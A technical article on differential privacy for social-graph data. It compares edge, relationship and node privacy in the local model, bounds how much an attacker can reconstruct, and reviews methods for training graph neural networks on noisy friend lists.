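Edge privacy also leaves the number of contacts roughly visible. If a phone sends its owner's degree with Laplace noise at ε = 1, the server can't tell 99 contacts from 100, but it can easily tell 100 from 4. The survey *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) notes that well-connected people still affect published results more than others do.

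### Local node differential privacy

Imola and colleagues, and later Hidano and Murakami, chose not to use node DP for local data collection. In the version they considered, two graphs are neighbouring if one has an extra person and that person's edges. The output must therefore hide whether someone takes part at all, but many apps send the server a user ID with every report.

Raskhodnikova and colleagues removed this obstacle in October 2026 by treating the list of participants as public and only their edges as secret. In local node differential privacy (LNDP), two graphs are neighbouring if they have the same people and differ only in one person's edges, any number of which may change. LNDP uses the same inequality as relationship DP, with δ added to the right-hand side.

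This definition accounts for the copies of a person's edges in other people's lists. If D's contacts change, every entry in D's list can change, and so can the entry for D in every other list. The budget has to cover the combined effect on all n reports. Some earlier papers used the term "local node privacy" for a weaker guarantee, which limits what each report reveals about its sender's list but does not cover the copies in friends' lists. If each report had a budget of ε in that sense, deleting a person's 100 edges would affect 101 reports, and the total privacy loss could reach 101ε.

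LNDP still depends on the other participants. If some of them break the protocol, it protects only the edges between those who follow it.

Randomised response is nearly useless under this definition. Raskhodnikova and colleagues show that it satisfies (ε, δ)-LNDP if each bit gets a budget of ε/√(8n ln(1/δ)). With 2,708 people, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each answer would be true 50.05% of the time. The usual central methods don't work either, because they first prune the graph until nobody has more than a set number of edges, and a phone that holds only its own list can't coordinate this with the others.

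Their alternative is to blur the degrees. With a step size s of 10, a phone whose owner has 14 contacts puts weight 0.6 on 10 and 0.4 on 20. If one contact disappears, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3. So one person can change their own weights completely but shift only 1/s of the weight in anyone else's report. Once s reaches √n, a person's combined effect on everyone else's reports, measured as a straight-line distance, is no larger than their possible effect on their own report. Each phone adds Gaussian noise to its weights, and the server averages the noisy weights to estimate how degrees are distributed.

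This suits dense graphs much better than sparse ones. For the Facebook graph with 22,470 pages, √n is about 150, while the average page has 15 edges. Blurring at that scale removes most of the differences between pages.

The same approach also estimates several other statistics. The table shows how the errors grow, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ.

| Statistic | Error under local node DP | Error under central node DP |
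|---|---|---|
| Number of edges, if nobody has more than D | (D√n + n)/ε | D/ε |
| Edge probability in a random graph | 1/(nε) | 1/n + 1/(n^1.5 ε) |
| Size of a large clique in an otherwise empty graph | 1/ε | 1/ε |

On a sparse graph, the guarantee can require noise larger than the edge count itself. For 2,708 people with at most 100 contacts each, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the algorithm's noise on the total has a standard deviation of about 15,500 edges. Cora, a graph with the same number of nodes, has only 5,278 edges. Raskhodnikova and colleagues proved that the error in the edge count must be at least of order n/ε for n participants, so the error in the average degree is at least of order 1/ε, however large the graph. The bound holds even if the server queries the phones over a fixed number of rounds.

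The proof compares an empty graph with a random graph in which everyone has d contacts, for d up to about 1/ε. It uses a third graph, in which d randomly chosen people are connected to everyone and there are no other edges. Deleting those d people's edges gives the empty graph, so group privacy keeps reports from the third graph close to those from the empty one. Everyone else in the third graph has d randomly chosen contacts, just as everyone does in the random graph. Each phone's report depends only on its owner's contact list, so reports from the random graph must also resemble those from the empty graph.

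### How it differs from local privacy for tables

In a table, each record belongs to one person and appears in one report. As a result, if a statistic doesn't depend on who the people are and has an error of at least 1/ε in the central model, its error in the local model is at least √n/ε. The clique estimate is an exception because every member of a clique of size k has k − 1 contacts. Thousands of phones send noisy copies of the same number, and averaging them removes most of the noise.

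For tables, allowing δ above zero adds nothing to what a one-round local mechanism can do, but under LNDP it allows more accurate estimates of clique size. With δ = 0, LNDP mechanisms cannot reliably distinguish cliques whose sizes differ by about 1/ε², while the clique estimate above distinguishes sizes that differ by about 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, these differences are roughly 100 and 10 people, ignoring constants. The gap arises because the privacy loss for k rewired people grows only like ε√k when δ = 0 and ε is small, which protects groups better but makes their size harder to estimate.

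### Counting triangles and other patterns

*Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (Raskhodnikova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to small patterns of edges, such as triangles. Its motivating example is a network of sexual relationships, where edge privacy would let an analyst approximate each person's number of partners.

To count triangles, the server publicly divides the participants at random into groups of three. In each group, two people use randomised response, each with half the budget, to report whether they are connected to both of the others. The server corrects each answer for the known error rate and multiplies the two. The product averages 1 if the three people form a triangle and 0 otherwise, so the server can add up the products and scale the total to the whole graph. Rewiring one person affects only the reports from one group, so the answers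 need far less noise than a full randomised list.

For a pattern of k nodes, the error grows as follows with the number of people n:

| | Edge privacy | Node privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Central | n^(k−2) | n^(k−1) |
| Local | n^(k−1) | n^(k−½) |

Raskhodnikova and colleagues proved that, under node privacy, no one-round local method can achieve a lower error rate than n^(k−½) for any pattern in which some node has at least two edges. Under edge privacy, the local rate is known to be optimal only for cliques and cycles. Moving from central to local collection thus multiplies the error by n under edge privacy but only by √n under node privacy, where the central error is already large.

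With 2,708 people, n^2.5 is about 380 million. If each person has at most 100 contacts, the graph can contain no more than 4.5 million triangles, so the estimate would be worthless. In a dense graph with billions of triangles, it could be useful. The methods in both papers release statistics, not a noisy graph that a server could use to train a GNN.

### A single tie, a meeting and a yearly upload

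Relationship DP suits the employee whose only secret is one meeting with a journalist. Node DP would add much more noise because it would also hide 99 other contacts that nobody minds revealing. But if the employee has also met the journalist's editor and photographer, those two edges make the third easier to guess, and the guarantee for hiding all three together weakens from ε to 3ε. Publishing only exact totals can also reveal relationships. Imola and colleagues describe a user who knows her own friends and the friendships among five other people. She can work out all three friends of someone else from the exact numbers of triangles and of pairs of edges that share a node.

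A private meeting of ten people is harder to hide, because it creates 45 edges, nine for each person. With one report per pair at ε = 1, the privacy loss is at most 9 for one person's attendance and at most 45 for the whole meeting. Under node DP at ε = 1, it is at most 1 for one person's attendance and at most 9 for the whole meeting, since removing the edges of nine people leaves the tenth with none. Neither definition protects a person if other members disclose their contacts. If one member publishes their contacts, nine edges become public, and anyone who knows that these edges came from a single meeting can infer the other 36. If nine members publish theirs, all of the tenth person's edges from the meeting are public, even if that person's phone never sent a report.

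Repeated collection weakens all of these guarantees. *Cycle Counting under Local Differential Privacy for Degeneracy-bounded Graphs* (2024) and *Communication Cost Reduction for Subgraph Counting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) both define edge LDP so that the budgets of all queries to the same person must add up to at most ε. If the app collects the contact list every year at ε = 1 with fresh noise, the total ε after five years is 5 for each entry and 10 for a relationship that both phones report.

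A phone could resend its first noisy list without further privacy loss, by the post-processing rule, but the server would never learn about new contacts. Redrawing only the entries that have changed would be worse, because any difference between two years' reports would prove that a contact had begun or ended, and the scheme would not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

A trusted server can use one privacy budget for the whole period. *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) treats the graph as a stream of new edges and applies a single ε to all the published results. Two streams are neighbouring if they differ in one update, so if the app logs a contact only once, that ε covers it in every later release. If the app logs the contact once a year for five years, that contact accounts for five updates, and the bound on privacy loss is again 5ε.

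| Definition | What it hides | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Edge LDP | One entry in one person's report | The other person's report of the same edge; roughly how many contacts someone has |
| Relationship DP | One edge across both people's reports, if both follow the protocol | Roughly how many contacts someone has; patterns that involve many edges |
| Central node DP | All of one person's edges in the published results | The true graph, to the trusted party; patterns that involve many people |
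| Local node DP | All of one person's edges across everyone's reports | Who takes part; edges to people who break the protocol; patterns that involve many people |

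## What a local guarantee proves about reconstruction

A short argument seems to show that local differential privacy rules out graph reconstruction:

1. Each phone's report satisfies ε-edge LDP.
2. The server computes the model from these reports and never uses the true edges.
3. By the post-processing rule, no kind of access to the model can reveal more about an edge than the reports do.
4. Therefore, graph reconstruction attacks fail.

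A correctly built system satisfies the first two statements, and the third follows from them. The fourth does not follow, because how much an attacker can recover also depends on ε and on what the attacker already knows. At ε = 7, a server could rebuild almost all of Cora from reports that satisfy edge LDP.

### From the reports to the model

Edge LDP is a property of the phone's randomising procedure, so it covers only what that procedure sends. If an app uploaded a report whenever the phone's owner met someone, the timing of the upload would reveal the meeting, however noisy the report was.

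The server can also train on features and labels, as long as nobody computed them from the true edges. This condition is easy to miss when a graph has no features of its own, because a GNN can then use each node's degree as its feature, as Hidano and Murakami mention. If the phones sent exact degrees, someone who knew about all but one of C's possible contacts could work out the last one by subtraction, and the guarantee would not hold for any finite ε. Counting degrees in the noisy graph avoids the problem.

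The post-processing rule has a short proof. Let b be the total privacy budget for a pair of people, which is ε if only one phone reports on the pair and 2ε if both do. Let R(G) be the full set of reports from a graph G, and let f stand for everything that happens afterwards, including the training, the queries and the attack. If G and G′ differ in one edge, then for any final result z

Pr[f(R(G)) = z] = Σᵣ Pr[R(G) = r] · Pr[f(r) = z]
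≤ e^b · Σᵣ Pr[R(G′) = r] · Pr[f(r) = z] = e^b · Pr[f(R(G′)) = z],

where the sums run over all possible sets of reports r. The factor Pr[f(r) = z] is the same for both graphs because f depends only on the reports.

The guarantee therefore holds whether the attacker has predictions, embeddings or weights, and however many queries they send. An influence attack may still recover every edge of the graph used to make the predictions, but that graph is the noisy one. The server is in the best position to reconstruct the original graph because it holds the reports themselves, so it might succeed even if an attack on the model fails.

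The proof no longer applies if the server trains on the noisy graph but uses the true edges for predictions, because the outputs then depend directly on those edges. Wu, Fang and colleagues point out the same problem in standard private training, which limits what the weights reveal about the training data but gives no protection at prediction time. A phone could make the prediction itself and keep the result private, but it would need the features of its owner's contacts, and asking the server for them would reveal who the contacts are.

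### How much the reports reveal about one pair

Suppose an attacker knows about every meeting in the log except whether C and D have met. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) recommends designing defences against someone this well informed, because they will then also stop attackers who know less. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = (Pr[reports | C and D have met] / Pr[reports | they have not]) × prior odds.

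The two graphs differ in one edge, so the ratio in brackets is at most e^b. The reports can therefore multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^b.

The same guarantee limits how reliable any test for the edge can be. Let FPR be the probability that the attacker predicts a meeting if there was none, and FNR the probability that they miss a real one. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives two inequalities by applying the definition once to the outputs that lead to a "yes" and once to those that lead to a "no":

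1 − FNR ≤ e^b · FPR,
1 − FPR ≤ e^b · FNR.

Adding them gives 2 − (FPR + FNR) ≤ e^b (FPR + FNR), and therefore

FPR + FNR ≥ 2 / (1 + e^b).

Under (b, δ)-differential privacy, the 2 becomes 2(1 − δ). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows the converse, that a mechanism is differentially private if every test satisfies these two inequalities.

The limit on the AUC follows from the same inequalities. As the attacker lowers the threshold for predicting an edge, both the detection rate 1 − FNR and the false positive rate rise, tracing a curve whose area is the AUC. The inequalities keep this curve below two straight lines. One rises from the origin with slope e^b, the other reaches the top right corner with slope e^(−b), and they meet where the detection rate is e^b/(1 + e^b) and the false positive rate is 1/(1 + e^b). The area below them is

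AUC ≤ e^b / (1 + e^b).

| Total budget b for the pair | Odds can grow by a factor of | Lowest possible FPR + FNR | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one report at ε = 1) | 2.7 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 (two reports at ε = 1) | 7.4 | 0.24 | 88% |
| 4 (two reports at ε = 2) | 55 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 10 (two reports at ε = 5) | 22,026 | 0.0001 | 99.995% |

A single randomised answer reaches these limits exactly, but two answers at ε = 1 each do not, because they contradict each other 39% of the time. They give an AUC of 82%, but the lowest possible sum of the two error rates remains 0.54, as with one answer. The second answer helps the attacker mainly when it agrees with the first.

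This AUC compares one pair of people in two versions of the graph. Published attacks compare different pairs in the same graph, which an attacker can rank by their features. On Cora, features alone give an AUC of 80.3%, even though the limit for a single pair would be 50% if the reports contained no information. A measured AUC above e^b/(1 + e^b) therefore doesn't prove that the noise was applied incorrectly.

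### Cora at different privacy budgets

Suppose each paper in Cora were a person whose phone sent a randomised neighbour list, and the attacker knew only the total number of edges. Every pair would then have the same prior probability of an edge, 0.14% (5,278 edges among 3,665,278 pairs). The table shows how this probability changes when both people's reports include the edge.

| ε per report | Connected pairs with two yeses | Unconnected pairs with two yeses | Probability of an edge after two yeses |
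|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,821 | 264,700 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4,095 | 52,000 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 4,789 | 8,200 | 37% |
| 4 | 5,090 | 1,180 | 81% |
| 5 | 5,208 | 164 | 97% |
| 7 | 5,268 | 3 | 99.9% |

At ε = 1, two yes reports multiply the odds of an edge by 7.4, but almost 99% of pairs with two yeses are still unconnected. The prior odds are 1 to 693, so an edge becomes more likely than not when e^(2ε) exceeds 693, near ε = 3.3. If only one phone reported on each pair, this would take ε = 6.5. At ε = 7 with two reports, an attacker who keeps every pair with two yeses recovers all but about ten of the edges and adds only about three false ones.

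Like this attacker, a server that wants an accurate model aims to recover the true graph. Before training, Zhu and colleagues estimate the graph by applying Bayes' rule to the two reports, and they prove that their estimate converges to the true graph as ε grows. They rightly add that this doesn't violate edge LDP, which permits such accuracy at a high ε.

The attacker may also start with a better guess. About 18% of Cora's pairs share a subject class, and these pairs contain 81% of the edges. Knowing that two papers share a class raises the prior probability of an edge to 0.65%, and two yes reports at ε = 1 then raise the probability to 4.6%. If other evidence has put the probability at 20%, the same two reports raise it to 65%.

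A high ε may be less safe for edges than experience with other kinds of data suggests. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) notes that private training with ε between 100 and a billion has stopped state-of-the-art attempts to reconstruct training data. Those attacks usually try to recover something very hard to guess, such as a complete training example. If the chance of guessing a secret is one in a trillion, a total budget below 27.6 keeps its posterior probability under one half. An edge in Cora has a prior of about one in 700, so its posterior probability can reach one half with a budget of only 6.5.

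### Limits on recovering the whole graph

If the edges are independent of one another, the limit for one pair extends to the whole graph. The main theorem of Swanberg and colleagues covers an attacker who makes many guesses at once and has a different prior probability pᵢ of being right about each. Whatever the mechanism outputs, the number of correct guesses is no larger, in the probabilistic sense, than the number of heads from independent coins that land heads with probability

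βᵢ = e^b / (e^b − 1 + 1/pᵢ).

This is Bayes' rule again, written for probabilities instead of odds. With Cora's density and b = 2, each βᵢ is 1.05%. An attacker who names 5,278 edges can expect at most 56 of them to be real, and the chance of getting more than 90 right is below 1 in 10,000.

An attacker might hope to do better by reading the output first and guessing only where it looks most informative. Imola, Pagh and Retschmeier (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Private Graph Optimization Problems using Reconstruction Attacks*, prove a limit for this strategy. Their secret is a string of d random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even if the attacker chooses which bits to guess, the expected number of correct guesses divided by the expected number of guesses is at most

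e^b / (1 + e^b) + dδ / (1 + e^b).

With δ = 0 and b = 2, the limit is 88%, the same as for a single pair. The result roughly fits tests on balanced samples, where half of the pairs are connected, if the attacker has no features to use. The limit is useful only if δ is very small. With one bit for each of Cora's pairs, even a δ of one in a million makes the second term so large that the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the attacker.

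In real graphs the edges are not independent. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Cut Release*, allow a mild form of dependence by fixing the degrees on one side of a random graph. Each of m nodes on the left has exactly d neighbours among m nodes on the right, and the attacker must guess d neighbours for each left node. With δ = 0, their proof limits the expected share of edges recovered to

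e^b · d / (m − d + 1).

To see why, we can delete one random edge before running the mechanism. The right-hand end of the deleted edge is equally likely to be any of m − d + 1 nodes, and the output contains no information about which. A guess of d neighbours includes it with probability at most d/(m − d + 1), and putting the edge back raises this probability by at most a factor of e^b. The argument applies to both local and central mechanisms. For 1,354 nodes on each side and d = 4, the attacker recovers at most 2.2% of the edges at b = 2, but this bound reaches 100% at about b = 5.8.

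### Correlated edges

Friendships form in clusters, so the edges in a social graph are correlated. A meeting of ten people, for example, creates 45 edges at once. Swanberg and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee breaks down when records are correlated, because one person's information can then also affect the output through other records.

*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) measures this effect by a mechanism's inferential privacy, the smallest ν for which no output can multiply the odds on one person's record by more than e^ν. If the records are independent, ν equals ε. If two records always match, as they might for identical twins, learning about one means learning about both, and ν can be 2ε. For n people whose records always match, ν can be nε.

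Suppose an attacker knows that ten people either all met or did not meet at all, and gives the meeting a one-in-a-million chance. Each of the 45 pairs sends one report at ε = 1. If the meeting took place, about 33 reports will be "yes" and 12 will be "no", which multiplies the odds by e^21, or roughly a billion. The attacker is then 99.9% sure that the meeting happened, and equally sure of every edge in it.

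This is consistent with the limit of e^1 for a single pair, which applies to an attacker who already knows about the other 44 pairs. That attacker would have been certain of the last edge before seeing any report. A less informed attacker learns much more from the reports but doesn't end up knowing more.

Weaker correlations reduce privacy less. Ghosh and Kleinberg describe correlations with a matrix of how strongly each person's data influences everyone else's. If every row sums to at most 1 − γ, then ν is at most 2ε/γ. With γ = 0.5, for example, the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^(4ε). As the row sums approach 1, the ratio of ν to ε can grow without limit, and small changes in correlation can sometimes have very large effects.

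It would be hard to show that a social network meets this condition. Each pair in a graph of Cora's size shares a person with 5,412 other pairs, so an average influence of 0.02% from each would push the row sum above 1. Dependence can also build up as a graph grows. In the Forest Fire model, each newcomer links to somebody and then to some of that person's contacts, so one early edge can affect many later ones.

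Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *PrivGraph* that edge privacy is well suited to email records, whose edges they treat as independent, but may not be enough for friendships. They suggest protecting k edges together, which takes k times the budget for the same accuracy. To hide all 45 edges of the meeting of ten with a total budget of 1, each report would need ε = 1/45 and would be true only 50.6% of the time. The operator would also have to decide in advance how large a group to protect.

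### Features and communities

An attacker can infer some edges without any reports, and no amount of noise in the neighbour lists can prevent this. For example, two people who work in the same small office have probably met, and two who fall ill with the same rare strain of a virus may have met.

An attacker can, however, learn about communities from the reports. For example, in a group of 100 people with 500 edges among its 4,950 pairs, one report per pair at ε = 1 lets anyone who holds the reports estimate the number of edges with a standard error of about 68. A typical group of 100 in a graph as sparse as Cora has about seven edges, so this group stands out. The attacker then knows that about 10% of its pairs are connected, and a "yes" report for one pair raises the probability that the pair is connected to 23%. Without this information, the same "yes" would raise the probability from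 0.14% to only 0.4%.

Edge privacy doesn't prevent this, since removing one edge changes the group's total by only 1. Many applications even depend on it. Liu and Meng designed a central mechanism that releases a synthetic graph in which every cut is approximately correct. A cut is the total weight of the edges between a set of nodes S and all the others, and analysts use cuts to find communities. For any γ up to 1/4, the error in every cut is at most

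γ · cut(S) + O(n log n / (εγ)).

An analyst can therefore learn how strongly any group connects to the rest of the graph, but the same paper's limit on recovering individual edges still applies. The accuracy guarantee is weak for sparse graphs. Without the unknown constant, the second term at ε = 1 and γ = 1/4 is about 86,000 for a graph of Cora's size, or 16 times Cora's number of edges. The guarantee becomes informative only when the average degree is well above 60.

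### What a person's own data adds

Defenders of differential privacy usually answer all three objections by saying that the definition limits what somebody can learn from a person's own data and was never meant to stop inferences that would be possible without that data. Yuan and colleagues call reconstruction from outside knowledge "orthogonal" to the guarantee, because an attacker with such knowledge could infer the edges even if nobody published them. Some such inferences are unavoidable. If a study finds that infections spread mainly within offices, anyone who knows where two people work learns something about whether they have met. Ghosh and Kleinberg cite an impossibility theorem by Dwork and Naor, which implies that no useful mechanism can prevent every such inference by an attacker with arbitrary outside knowledge.

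The reply is convincing for features. The attacker could have made the same guesses if the app had never collected any contacts, and the remedy is to protect the features.

A local guarantee is less convincing for communities. One member's edges hardly affect the group's total, so a person who refused to take part would be just as exposed. But the attacker learned about the community from the app's data. Everyone in the group has lost some privacy compared with never collecting the graph, even though no single report caused much of the loss.

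The reply is weakest for correlated edges, because many of them can belong to the same person. Each person at the meeting of ten has nine edges from it, which are their own data, but edge LDP protects these edges only one at a time. The other 36 edges belong to other people and can reveal the meeting on their own. If one of the ten leaves their phone at home and nobody reports on them, the remaining reports at ε = 1 typically still raise the attacker's probability of the meeting from one in a million to 94%.

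When ε is small, a user deciding whether to report one more contact can rely on edge LDP, because that contact adds little to what an attacker can infer. But edge LDP does not usefully limit what the reports reveal together when the edges are strongly correlated, and an operator has to consider this when deciding whether to collect the graph at all.

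## Randomising friend lists and repairing the noisy graph

The most direct way to make a neighbour list private is to apply randomised response to every entry. But nearly all the entries in a real list are 0s, and the phone turns a fixed share of them into 1s. At a low ε, false contacts far outnumber real ones, so the noisy graph needs repair before a GNN can learn much from it.

### The density problem

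Suppose each paper in Cora were a person with a phone. A paper with 4 neighbours has 2,703 non-neighbours, and at ε = 1 its phone flips about 27% of all entries. The expected number of neighbours in its report is

4 × 0.731 + 2,703 × 0.269 ≈ 3 + 727 = 730.

Only 3 of the 730 are real. The table gives the expected numbers for this paper and for a page with 15 neighbours in the Facebook graph.

| ε | Cora paper: real | Cora paper: false | Facebook page: real | Facebook page: false |
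|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 727 | 11.0 | 6,039 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 128 | 14.3 | 1,065 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 18 | 14.9 | 150 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 20 |

At a fixed ε, the number of false neighbours grows in proportion to the number of people, but most people's number of real neighbours does not. For someone with d real neighbours among n people, the real ones outnumber the false ones only if ε exceeds ln((n − 1 − d)/d). This threshold is 6.5 for the Cora paper, 7.3 for the Facebook page, and 10.6 for an average user of Orkut, a social network with three million members.

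At ε = 1, a GCN layer trained on such a graph would average each Cora paper with about 730 others, 727 of them random. Averages over that many random papers are all much the same, so every paper ends up with a similar vector, and its own features contribute only about 1/731 of it. GraphSAGE is less affected because it has separate weights for a node's own vector and can learn to ignore the neighbours.

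The noise also makes the graph take up much more storage space. A server can normally store a sparse graph as a list of edges, but after randomised response at ε = 1, 27% of all possible entries are 1s, so a list saves no space and the server needs about one bit for every entry of the adjacency matrix. Hidano and Murakami put this at 1 TB for Orkut, compared with about 30 MB for a noisy graph with only as many edges as the real one. The 30 MB figure allows just one bit for each neighbour on a list. Storing the neighbours' ID numbers would take nearly 1 GB, still about a thousand times less than the dense graph.

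Randomised response also slows down training. On artificial graphs with 4,000 nodes each, training took about 19,000 seconds with randomised response and 1,500 seconds with a sparse noisy graph. For graphs with 40,000 nodes, Hidano and Murakami estimate that training would take 21 days with randomised response and 4 hours with a sparse noisy graph.

### Keeping the degrees

Their remedy, degree-preserving randomised response, shortens the list before the phone sends it. The phone splits its privacy budget into ε₁ for the degree and ε₂ for the list.

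1. It counts its owner's contacts, d, and adds Laplace noise: d* = d + Lap(1/ε₁).
2. It applies randomised response to the list, keeping each entry with probability p = e^ε₂/(1 + e^ε₂).
3. It computes a sampling probability, q = d* / (d*(2p − 1) + (n − 1)(1 − p)), and moves any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
4. It keeps each 1 in the randomised list with probability q, changes the other 1s to 0s, and sends the result.

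The denominator of q is the expected number of 1s that step 2 produces for someone with d* contacts, so thinning by q leaves about d* of them. The phone uses the true list twice, once for the degree and once for the entries, so the mechanism satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂)-edge LDP by sequential composition. The thinning uses no extra privacy budget because it is post-processing.

For the same Cora paper, with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.9, randomised response produces about 784 neighbours, slightly more than before because the list now gets less of the budget. If the noisy degree is exactly 4, then q is 4/784, or 0.5%, and about four neighbours remain. But thinning removes real and false neighbours at the same rate, so the share of real ones stays at about 1 in 276. If every paper had four neighbours, the 2,708 lists would contain about 10,800 neighbours, of which 39 would be real.

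The rule for splitting the budget is

ε₁ = max{ √(8/(n_max − 1)), 0.1ε },

where n_max is the number of nodes in the largest graph. It comes from a bound on the variance of the final degree, (n_max − 1)/4 + 2/ε₁². The first term covers the random flips and thinning, the second the Laplace noise, and the square root in the rule is the value of ε₁ at which the two are equal. The first term is very pessimistic for a sparse graph. For the Cora paper it is 677, while the actual variance after thinning to four neighbours is about 4. The Laplace noise contributes 200, so it accounts for almost all of the uncertainty about the degree.

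Hidano and Murakami tested the mechanism on the task of classifying whole graphs.

| Collection | Graphs | Label to predict | Average nodes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 4,999 discussion threads | Which of five forums a thread is from | 508.5 | 2.3 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 discussion threads | Question-and-answer or discussion community | 429.6 | 2.3 |
| GitHub StarGazers | 12,725 follower networks | Machine-learning or web-development project | 113.8 | 4.1 |

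The experiments compared degree-preserving randomised response with three baselines: plain randomised response, a mechanism that adds Laplace noise to every entry and keeps only the largest results, and a method that discards the private users. Degree-preserving randomised response had the best or almost the best accuracy in every test. At ε = 1, with 20% of users publishing their true lists, its accuracy and AUC were within about 0.1 of those of a model trained on the true graphs. Plain randomised response gained little from the public lists because the private users' long false lists swamped them.

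The method can do well with so few real edges because these graphs have no node features. The GNN gives every node the same starting value, so summing over a node's neighbours just counts them, and this count, the node's degree, helps predict the label. On REDDIT-BINARY, for instance, people in discussion communities tend to have more connections than people in question-and-answer communities.

Even the degrees are only approximate. At ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 10 in all three collections, several times the average degree. For a user with two contacts, the noisy degree is negative about 41% of the time, and the phone then sends an empty list. Because negative values become zero while positive ones stay, such a user reports about six neighbours on average. Users with hundreds of contacts still have clearly higher noisy degrees than most others.

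Node classification depends on who a node's neighbours are, so a friend list of the right length but with the wrong names harms classification. Zhu and colleagues found that degree-preserving randomised response did worse at this than their own method. They also cite a test of DPGCN, a central mechanism that selects as many edges as the true graph has. In that test, every edge it selected at ε = 1 was false.

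### Blink: estimating each edge

Their method, Blink, repairs the graph on the server. Each phone uses a share s of its privacy budget ε for its owner's degree and the rest for the friend list, so ε_d = sε and ε_a = (1 − s)ε. It sends the degree with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε_d and the full list after randomised response at ε_a. Both people in a pair report on their relationship, so the total budget for that relationship is 2ε.

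The server first estimates how likely each edge is from the noisy degrees alone. It uses the β-model, a standard model of random graphs in which each person i has a number βᵢ that represents how well connected they are. The probability of an edge between i and j is

pᵢⱼ = e^(βᵢ + βⱼ) / (1 + e^(βᵢ + βⱼ)).

The server looks for values of β that make each person's expected degree, the sum of pᵢⱼ over everyone else, equal to their noisy degree d̃ᵢ. It first moves any noisy degree below 1 or above n − 2 to the nearest of those limits, because otherwise no solution may exist. Then it sets every β to zero and repeats the update

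βᵢ ← ln d̃ᵢ − ln Σⱼ 1/(e^(−βⱼ) + e^(βᵢ))

until the values settle. In a sparse graph, the resulting odds of an edge are roughly the product of the two people's degrees divided by the sum of all degrees. For two Cora papers with 4 neighbours each, this is 16/10,556, or about 1 to 660. For papers with 60 and 35 neighbours, it is about 1 to 5.

In the next step, the server combines this prior with the two reports by Bayes' rule:

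Pᵢⱼ = qᵢⱼpᵢⱼ / (qᵢⱼpᵢⱼ + q′ᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)).

Here qᵢⱼ is the probability of the two answers if the edge exists, and q′ᵢⱼ is their probability if it does not. Two yeses multiply the odds that the edge exists by e^(2ε_a), two noes divide them by the same factor, and one of each leaves them unchanged. If ε = 4 and the phones use a tenth of it for degrees, then ε_a is 3.6 and the factor is about 1,340.

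| Reports | Two papers with 4 neighbours | Papers with 60 and 35 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.15% | 17% |
| Two yeses | 67% | 99.6% |
| One yes, one no | 0.15% | 17% |
| Two noes | 0.0001% | 0.015% |

Finally, the server turns these probabilities into a graph for training, in one of three ways:

- The hard version keeps an edge if Pᵢⱼ is above 0.5 and drops every other pair.
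- The soft version keeps all pairs and uses Pᵢⱼ as a weight when the GNN combines neighbours.
- The hybrid version adds up all the probabilities to estimate the number of edges, keeps that many of the most likely pairs, and weights them by Pᵢⱼ.

Zhu and colleagues tested the hard, soft and hybrid versions of Blink on Cora, Citeseer, the Facebook graph and LastFM, a music site's friendship network, at every whole number of ε from 1 to 8. From ε = 1 to 3, the hard version was the safer choice because it roughly matched a model that ignores the graph, while the soft version sometimes did much worse. At ε = 1, almost all of a Cora paper's possible neighbours are unconnected to it and have tiny weights, but these weights add up to roughly the paper's noisy degree, which is usually more than the weight of 1 on its own features. From ε = 4 to 6, the soft version was usually better than the hard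 one because it also uses pairs that fall just short of the threshold. The hybrid stayed close to the better of the two throughout. From ε = 6 upwards, Blink was about as accurate as a GNN trained on the true graph.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoGS*, reran Blink with a GCN and published exact accuracies for the middle of this range.

| Graph | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.0% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
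| Citeseer | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| LastFM | 70.9% | 70.6% | 78.9% |

Both groups chose the share s by trying five values and keeping the one that worked best on validation data. For the soft version on Citeseer, the best share was 90% at ε = 1, when the lists are too noisy to help much, and 10% at ε = 8. Zhu and colleagues do not count this search towards the privacy budget. In a real app, each new value of s would require new reports from the phones, so trying five values at ε each would use a budget of 5ε. The operator would have to fix s in advance or tune it on a public graph, so real accuracy might be somewhat lower.

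### Solitude: learning a sparser graph

Solitude, an earlier method, makes the repair part of the training. Lin, Li and Wang (2022), in *Towards Private Learning on Decentralized Graphs With Local Differential Privacy*, let the server adjust the graph and the GNN's weights in turn to minimise

L(B, θ) + λ₁‖Ã − B‖² + λ₂‖B‖₁.

Ã is the noisy adjacency matrix, B the repaired one and θ the weights. L is the usual training error, and the second term keeps B close to the reports. The third term penalises the total size of B's entries, which favours a sparse graph.

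The last two terms do not depend on whether a reported edge is real. Without L, and with λ₁ = 1, the best value is 1 − λ₂/2 for every reported 1 and 0 for every reported 0, so all reported edges shrink by the same amount. Only L can favour some reported edges over others, and it favours those that help the model predict the training labels.

Lin and colleagues tested edge budgets only from 7 to 8.9, and they also randomised the node features. Their method improved accuracy on Cora by 7.6% to 18.6% compared with training on the unrepaired graph. At ε = 7, randomised response added about 6,600 false 1s to Cora's adjacency matrix and kept nearly all of the 10,556 true 1s, so about 60% of the reported edges were real before any repair. Zhu and colleagues built their own version of the method and ran it at budgets from 1 to 8, where it did about as well as plain randomised response.

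### Repair as reconstruction

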